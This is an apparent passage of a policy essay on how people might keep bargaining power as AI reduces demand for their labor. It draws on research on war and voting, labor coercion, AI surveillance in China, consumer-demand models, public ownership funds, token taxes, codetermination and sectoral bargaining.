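Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni's *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) argues that a ruler who needs citizens to fight hard can promise them a share of the country's wealth afterward, but has little reason to pay once the war is over. If soldiers can vote, they can make the government keep the promise.

Countries have often extended the vote during or soon after wars fought by mass armies. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, and let men who had served in the war vote from 19. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. But Sweden adopted full democracy after the First World War without having fought in it, amid mass protests and news of revolution abroad. About a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, yet Southern states kept most Black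 citizens from voting for another two decades.

States have wanted large armies only in some periods. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railroads made it possible to move and feed huge armies in the nineteenth century, and by the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons had made such armies less useful. The study explains army size, not voting rights, but it implies that most people's military leverage had begun to shrink well before AI.

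Britain stopped drafting soldiers in 1960, the United States in 1973 and Germany in 2011, and none of them took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. So even if mass armies helped people win the vote, people in these countries were able to keep it without them. However, their governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and their smaller armies were still made up of people.

Automated forces could end the need for most of those people too. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) thinks drones are unlikely to replace all soldiers soon but would make governments less dependent on human soldiers. Ordinary citizens might keep some influence by paying for wars through taxes. They might also get their own autonomous weapons, which would make revolt a greater threat again, though terrorists and criminals would get them too.

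### When being needed leads to coercion

Scarce labor doesn't always make people freer. Suppose a landowner in a thinly populated country has to pay a free worker 7 silver coins a year, because other landowners would pay that much. Keeping a worker by force costs him 5, with 3 for food and 2 for guards, so force saves him 2 coins a year. If labor becomes scarcer and the free wage rises to 9, force saves him 4, which gives him more reason to use it. But if workers can easily run away to a city and guarding each one costs 7, keeping a worker by force costs 10, more than the free wage.

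Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky argue in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) that a labor shortage can raise the value of what workers produce, which encourages employers to use force, but can also give workers better options elsewhere, which makes force less worthwhile. These opposing effects may help explain why serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord's land, declined in Western Europe in the centuries after the Black Death but spread in Eastern Europe.

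In Russia, land was plentiful and people were scarce. Peasants who could move might have made landowners compete for them. The state, which needed the landowners to serve it, gradually restricted peasants' movement until, by the mid-seventeenth century, those on private estates were legally serfs, as Dower and colleagues describe. Alexander II began to free them in 1861, after defeat in the Crimean War and a rise in peasant unrest. He had warned in 1856 that if the state did not abolish serfdom, the peasants might do so themselves.

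Being needed therefore gives people leverage only if they can refuse or leave. This history also suggests that AI could make people freer, since nobody has a reason to force people to do work that a machine does more cheaply. But AI surveillance could also make it cheaper to control the workers employers still need. In the example, cutting the cost of guarding each worker from 7 coins to 1 would make force profitable again.

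### Surveillance instead of concessions

Dictators have trouble finding out who opposes them because people hide their views. Boix (2021) argues in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that with better information, dictators could arrest a few organizers before a protest, which would take fewer resources and anger fewer people than attacking a crowd. By 2017, China had 176 million surveillance cameras, many of which could turn passersby's features into data.

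*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, links Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition to records of protests. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. To separate this effect from other causes, the researchers looked at good weather, which makes protests more likely. It did so less in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including products for private customers.

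This evidence is early and covers cameras and image recognition, not AI that can follow millions of conversations. It also concerns local protests in a strong state, so it doesn't show that the technology could save a government facing a nationwide uprising. Another paper by the same researchers, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than mature democracies to import this technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest.

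Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) found that when Chinese counties gained digital surveillance through a national program called the Golden Shield, they spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Surveillance lets a government identify and arrest its opponents, so it no longer has to keep the whole population content and can spend less on everyone else.

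Opponents, too, can use digital technology to spread news and let each other know they won't be protesting alone. But Boix finds little evidence that this has helped movements turn dictatorships into democracies.

### How large is the threat to existing democracies?

Boix expects AI to do the most political harm in poorer countries and dictatorships, where it could destroy industrial jobs and strengthen repression. In rich democracies, he expects politicians who fear losing elections to respond to workers' losses with training, redistribution or regulation. Von Knebel thinks established democracies are also in danger, mainly because elites would need people's labor less and would lose more to redistribution as inequality grew. Automated armies and cheaper repression would add to the danger.

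Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, which depends on whether people can organize and whether the army will stop them. The study of the Swing riots, in which laborers used fire and hammers, tests the role of fear more directly. Von Knebel's stronger argument is that elites could also gain from democracy because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers.

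Boix and von Knebel also differ on whether AI's owners would tolerate democracy. Rich people have less to fear from voters when they can move their wealth abroad, since governments then hesitate to tax it heavily. Boix thinks this will hold for AI because digital know-how can move anywhere. Von Knebel warns that data and computing power may be hard to move, like oil fields, which would give owners more reason to keep voters from power. Both could be right about different owners, since software is much easier to move abroad than a data center.

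Boix's best evidence is that none of the 69 breakdowns of democracy between 1800 and 2007 happened in a country with income per person above $10,000. But V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, has since classified Hungary, where income was well above that level, as an autocracy that holds elections. The data also offer less reassurance about a world where AI replaces labor, because every rich democracy in them still depended on its people's work.

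Boix's argument also holds only if politicians fear voters more than donors. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10 to 15% of the money in federal campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. Boix warns that the owners of AI could use their growing wealth in the same way, to drown out the majority and to keep rivals out of their markets.

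## What could replace scarce labor as a source of leverage

If employers and governments no longer need people's work, taxes and military service, people will need something else that the other side wants and can't take from them. A grant like the truck driver's gives whoever pays it nothing they want, and they can stop paying it. Votes, purchases, property and legal rights at work look more promising, though some of them provide income without leverage.

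### Votes and the law

Retired people sell almost no labor, yet governments treat them with care. According to the Census Bureau, about 75% of US citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with 48% of those under 25. In May 1981, the Reagan administration proposed cutting Social Security for people who retired early, and the Senate rejected the idea 96–0 about a week later. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security made older Americans influential by giving them money, free time and a benefit to defend. People who lived on payments from AI profits might defend those payments in the same way.

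The comparison may be too hopeful, because retired people live among workers who still have leverage. Workers expect to retire, and many would have to support their parents if pensions fell, so a government that cuts pensions also angers the people who keep the economy running. Workers also count the votes, staff the courts and serve in the police force that a defeated president would need to stay in office. No country has yet had an electorate whose work nobody needed, though oil-rich Kuwait, whose parliament is now suspended, came fairly close.

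For now, politicians need votes, and they can lose some over AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties. *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026), from the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, reports that seven in ten people in the UK worry about AI's economic effects. It adds that the health service may drop its contracts with the American data company Palantir after workers and the public campaigned against them.

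Voters have been better at blocking AI projects than at getting laws passed. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted about $98 billion of American data center projects that opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. That November, Georgia's voters replaced two of the five commissioners who regulate electricity prices, after a campaign about rising power bills and data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to pause advanced AI development (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). The bill has not become law. *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (Axios, 2026) describes Congress as on the sidelines.

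Local opposition to data centers gives people some leverage, because a data center needs land, electricity and a permit, and a town can refuse the permit. But the company can try another town, and a state or national government can take the decision away from local officials.

Losing work might also make people less likely to vote. When the textile factory in Marienthal, an Austrian village, closed around 1930, researchers led by Marie Jahoda found that residents lost interest in politics and borrowed about half as many library books as before, despite having more free time. Steven Rosenstone's *Economic Adversity and Voter Turnout* (1982) found that unemployed Americans were less likely to vote, but Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky's *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* (2014) found that turnout rose in places where unemployment was higher. Both findings can be true if people who lose their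 jobs withdraw from politics while their worried neighbors vote. If so, a society where most people had lost their work could be less politically active than one where most people feared losing it.

People who do vote may not choose parties that would give them more leverage. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Among those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, the belief that the political system is rigged rose most steeply in people who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status. Earlier research that Jacobs reviews found that workers hurt by automation often turned to right-wing populist parties, many of which don't favor larger payments to such workers.

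### Do owners need customers?

A company that sells cars needs people who can afford them, which seems to give its owners a reason to keep the public prosperous. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines when this reason holds. In its model, everyone buys one of each good in the same order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. Modern firms can make these goods cheaply but need skilled staff, whom AI then replaces.

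Suppose each good sells for $1,000 and costs $400 to make, not counting skilled staff. Unskilled workers earn $20,000 and buy the first 20 goods, while skilled workers earn $40,000 and buy all 40. When AI replaces the skilled workers, their income falls to $20,000 too. Firms that make the first 20 goods sell as much as before and save the cost of their skilled staff, but firms that make the other 20 lose all their customers.

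A basic income could bring some of those customers back. The table shows what happens if the government taxes profits at one third and shares out the revenue, which comes to $5,000 a person.

| | No basic income | Basic income of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's income | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Profit per customer, goods 1–20 | $600 | $400 |
| Profit per customer, goods 21–25 | $0 | $400 |
| Profit per customer, goods 26–40 | $0 | $0 |
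| All firms' profit per person | $12,000 | $10,000 |

If the owner of the firm that makes good 25 controlled the government, he would choose exactly this tax, since it is the lowest one that lets people afford his product. If the government couldn't collect that much, he would rather block AI and keep the skilled workers employed. But if firms compete for influence by paying politicians, the makers of the first 20 goods win, because the tax costs them $4,000 per person and the makers of the next five gain only $2,000 from it. Saint-Paul finds that lobbying then leads to AI with no basic income.

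There are exceptions. If public pressure made high taxes unavoidable once AI arrived, the makers of necessities would want to block AI. If owners care about staying in business for its own sake, the makers of luxuries might also pay enough to block it.

Owners as a group don't gain from the basic income. If they give someone $1,000 and she spends it on a product that costs $400 to make, they get the $1,000 back but are $400 worse off. A single owner can gain only because the others pay. Customers therefore have leverage over owners only if their money comes from a source other than the owners. In Saint-Paul's model it comes from unskilled work, which AI never replaces. If AI took over that work too, the makers of necessities would also lose their customers, but owners as a group would still lose by paying people to shop. They could instead use the machines to make what they themselves want,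 like the family in Carvalho's example.

Firms can also destroy demand they would prefer to keep. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day, spends half her income on the industry's products, and can be replaced by AI for $30 a day. If she recovers 30% of her lost income after being laid off, the industry loses $35 a day in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that dismisses her saves $70 a day and loses only $3.50 in sales, while the other nine together lose $31.50.

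Some jobs are harder to hand over to AI than others. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 a day for the hardest. A firm deciding alone would automate every job where this cost is below $66.50, which is 66.5% of jobs. If the ten firms decided together, they would automate 35%.

| | Firms decide alone | Firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
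| Jobs automated | 66.5% | 35% |
| Fall in workers' income | 47% | 25% |
| Gain in daily profit per original job | $1.16 | $6.13 |

Firms can foresee that replacing workers will reduce sales and still do it, because each firm does better by automating whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income raises sales but doesn't change how much a firm saves by replacing a worker. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision to automate either. Giving workers shares reduces the excess automation but doesn't end it unless workers spend all their income on the industry's products. A tax of $31.50 a day on each automated job would make every firm stop at automating 35% of its jobs, because each firm would have to pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates.

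The size of the effect is uncertain. In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and nobody spends the money that firms pay for AI. But some of that money would go to workers such as the electricians who build data centers, and they would spend some of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the problem may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly.

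Even large losses in sales don't work as a threat, because nobody can offer to restore the sales in return for a concession, and the firm that causes the losses bears little of them itself. A boycott can work as a threat because it targets one firm and ends when that firm gives in. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black residents, who made up about three-quarters of bus passengers, stayed off the buses for 381 days in 1955 and 1956. The bus company was ready to end segregated seating well before the city was, and a court ruling finally forced the change. The boycotters could hold out because most of them earned wages from employers other than the bus company. People who received their income from the firm or government they wanted to boycott would be in a much weaker position.

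### Owning part of the AI economy

If income moves from workers to capital owners, one response is to make everyone an owner. Shares are harder to take away than a grant, because courts protect property and a company can't cancel the dividend of just one critic. But small shareholders have little leverage because they have little to withhold. When one of them sells her shares, someone else buys them, and the company keeps its data centers and the money it originally raised.

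Shareholders can vote, but companies often give their founders more votes. Roosevelt Institute's *Giving Workers More Power to Bargain Over AI* (2026) treats Anthropic's upcoming sale of shares to the public as a reason to give workers more power, but buying those shares would give workers hardly any. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and the seven founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

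A public fund could own shares on everyone's behalf. Alaska puts part of its oil income into one, and it has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 1999, politicians asked voters whether the government could spend some of the fund's earnings, and 83% said no. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which dropped to $1,022 a person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans had no way to make the fund pay, so the dividend depended on their influence over politicians. Putting the dividend itself into the constitution would have made it safer.

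Token taxes would raise money for such payments. AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, and Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage tax to the bill. Governments would collect it where the customer is, so countries without AI companies could benefit too. Cloud companies, which run many of the models, would check the token counts against their own records. If that failed, the tax office would assume a typical count for that kind of model or inspect the model itself. Only inspecting the model works reliably today. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers could also avoid the tax.

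Irwin and colleagues would tax AI only when final customers buy it, because taxing AI that firms use in production would discourage investment. An employer who replaced a clerk with AI wouldn't pay the tax, so it wouldn't protect the clerk's job in the way an automation tax might. It would also do little for her leverage, because the government would receive the money and she would depend on it to pass the money on.

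*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that governments could later withhold the wealth they share out. It suggests giving each person a key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could switch on or lease to others. People could then refuse to let others use their portion, much as workers can refuse to work.

Of these forms of ownership, only this one is designed to give people something to withhold. Suppose the keys control 40% of a country's computing power. If a quarter of the keyholders switch theirs off in protest, the country loses 10%. But if total computing power doubles every year and the new machines have no keys, the keys control only 5% after three years, and the same protest stops about 1%. To prevent this decline, the law would have to add keys to new data centers as fast as companies built them.

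People would also have to keep their keys. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply because they needed cash. Banning the sale of keys and keeping leases short would help. The bigger difficulty is that the machines would sit in buildings that companies own and the government can enter. Workers can refuse to work, but a government that controls the hardware might be able to bypass a key or replace the chip.

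| Form of ownership | What people could withhold | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies | Votes, if the shares carry enough of them | Governments, if courts allow it |
| Public fund that pays dividends | Nothing | Legislators, unless a constitution protects the dividend |
| Payments from a token tax | Nothing | Legislators |
| Keys to computing power | The use of the machines | Whoever controls the hardware, or builds more without keys |

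### Income guarantees and job security

Some proposals try to make the leverage of existing workers last longer. In the Nash formula, a better outside option raises the wage. The job in the earlier example brings in $100 an hour and pays $55 when the worker could get $40 elsewhere and the employer could earn $30 by using AI instead. If the state guaranteed the equivalent of $60 an hour to anyone who left a job, the wage would rise to $65. The worker could also object to dangerous conditions at less risk, since losing the job would cost her $5 an hour instead of $15.

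A universal basic income, by contrast, wouldn't change her gain from working in this formula, because she would receive it whether or not she kept the job. It could still help her last longer without pay during a dispute.

Higher unemployment benefits had almost no effect on wages in Austria, perhaps because few employees would really have quit to live on them. Workers could more believably threaten to quit if they were guaranteed an income close to full pay. In Jacobs's survey, most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, although a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. The median person who worked mainly for the money would leave for 70% of their salary, compared with 80% for those who valued the work itself. People who thought AI was likely to take their job would accept a little less. These are all answers to a hypothetical question,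 and a government can cut a guarantee as easily as a dividend.

The main objection is that making labor more expensive speeds up automation. With the guarantee, the worker in the example won't accept less than $60 an hour, so her employer switches to AI once it could earn him $40. Without the guarantee, he would switch only once it could earn him $60. Grace Lordan and David Neumark found some evidence of this effect in *People Versus Machines* (2018). When American minimum wages rose by $1, the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were automatable fell by 0.43 percentage points. The effect was small, but machines could do far fewer jobs then.

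Job security weakens the employer's fallback by making it more expensive to replace a worker with AI. If dismissing her would cost the equivalent of $10 an hour in severance and delay, AI that could earn $30 is worth only $20 to her employer. Her wage rises from $55 to $60, and he won't replace her until AI could earn him $70. This helps people who already have jobs, but an employer deciding whether to hire someone can avoid the severance by using AI from the start. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler found signs that plants used more capital per worker after American state courts made it harder to dismiss people. Because the recent fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs came mainly from reduced hiring, stronger job security could make their position worse.

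### Bargaining for a whole industry

Nearly 90% of American workers, about 130 million people, have no union to represent them, according to Axios. Unionized workers usually bargain with one employer at a time, and a firm that agrees to limits on AI may lose business to one that doesn't. Sectoral bargaining addresses this by setting common standards for every workplace in an industry or region, as the Economic Policy Institute explains. It is common in Europe but has not traditionally been part of American labor law. *Modeling the Impact of Sectoral Bargaining for U.S. Workers* (Bernstein, Glass and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adopting it could more than double the share of American workers with a collective agreement.

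The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, from November 2026, recommends both sectoral bargaining and industry standard boards. On these boards, representatives of workers, employers and often the public recommend or set minimum conditions for an industry. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough without sectoral bargaining.

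In 2023 California created a fast-food council and set a minimum wage of $20 an hour for large chains from April 2024. The state could enforce the wage, so pay rose without a strike. Jeffrey Clemens and colleagues estimated that the policy eliminated about 18,000 jobs, while Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy found no loss of employment.

Sectoral rules would stop AI-using firms from undercutting others in the same industry, but they wouldn't stop foreign firms or new kinds of business that the rules don't cover. They also depend on other sources of leverage. A union that bargains for a whole industry still needs to be able to stop work, and a standards board needs politicians who care about workers' votes. Sectoral bargaining makes this leverage more effective but doesn't replace it.

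### Seats on the board

Workers could also help decide whether to automate. Roosevelt Forward's *To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power* suggests that regulators require worker representation on decision-making boards. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the think tank IPPR, proposes a similar system for Britain. It also proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, and creating a fund that workers could spend on union membership, training or legal help as they move between jobs.

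Germany has the best-known system of this kind, called codetermination. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees and half of it in those with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

A change in German law in August 1994 made it possible to measure the effects of giving workers seats on company boards. New stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees no longer had to give workers a third of the board seats, but existing ones still did. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Board seats had no measurable effect on wages or on workers' share of the firm's income. They didn't reduce investment either, and companies with worker representatives may have built up more capital.

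This result is reassuring for owners, but it suggests that board seats would do little to replace workers' lost bargaining power, since workers with a third of the votes can be outvoted on any decision. The seats may still give workers early warning of plans to automate, but the study predates generative AI, so it can't show how workers would use that warning.

Worker representatives at Volkswagen can veto building or moving a factory, because they hold half the seats on the board and a special law requires two-thirds of the board to approve such decisions. In 2024 the company considered closing German factories for the first time. After large strikes, it agreed to avoid immediate closures but still planned to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030, without compulsory layoffs. Together, the veto and the strikes did more to protect the factories and their existing workers than to preserve the number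 of jobs.

German works councils, which employees elect at each workplace, can block technology that monitors staff until the employer reaches an agreement with them or wins in arbitration. Powers like these come closest to replacing scarce labor as a source of leverage inside the firm, because the employer needs the council's consent even when it doesn't need anyone's work. But a firm that runs without people has no employees to elect a council, and parliament can change the law that gives councils their powers.

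### The case for acting early

If workplace rules depend on political support and the ability to strike, they should be easier to win while employers still need people. The TUC argues that British workers have this advantage now. Only about one in six UK firms is adopting AI, and managers need their staff's knowledge to make it useful. Ford rehired veteran engineers after problems with its AI systems. Many workers use AI secretly because they fear their employers will give them more work, so firms may not learn how to use it well unless they offer workers something in return.

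That advantage may not last. The top score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled within four months of the TUC's article. Once an employer has learned how to organize the work around AI, staff can't bargain with that knowledge again.

Ordinary people's political influence could shrink as well. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) describe a feedback loop in which inequality gives the rich more influence, which weakens democracy, and a weakened democracy does less to reduce inequality. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass token taxes while they still have reasons to look after their citizens. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will displace doesn't justify delay.

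Acting early pays off only if the rules last. Suppose a union expects to keep its leverage for three more years. It could win either a raise of $4 an hour for those three years or a rule worth $1 an hour for 20 years. Counting $1 an hour for one year as 1, the raise is worth 12. If there is a 10% chance each year that a later government repeals the rule for good, the rule's expected value is only about 9, so the raise is better. At a 2% chance, the rule is worth almost 17. Workers who will soon lose their leverage should care more about how hard a concession would be to undo than about its size.

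But rules that are hard to repeal are also hard to correct. Nobody knows which jobs AI will change most, and rules written now would reflect the interests of people who are already organized. Dockworkers and screenwriters can win staffing rules, while a 22-year-old looking for a first office job isn't represented in the negotiations. Higher labor costs could also hasten the automation that workers fear, and taxes on AI could drive investment abroad. If Long is right that AI won't reduce workers' share of income, countries would have taken on these problems unnecessarily.

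The TUC points out that Nordic countries, where unions have more say over technology, are among the heaviest users of AI. So worker influence doesn't seem to prevent adoption, although those countries' wealth and well-educated workforces may also explain their heavy use. The objection about costs applies more strongly to rules that make every worker more expensive than to rules that give workers a say in how a firm introduces AI.

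Governments could also pass rules now that take effect only if a set condition is met. Irwin and colleagues suggest that token taxes could start only once AI companies' profits pass a threshold. A law could also introduce an income guarantee if labor's share of income fell below, say, 50%. This would avoid raising the cost of labor or AI based on a forecast that may be wrong. But by the time the condition was met, people might have too little leverage to stop the government from repealing the law.
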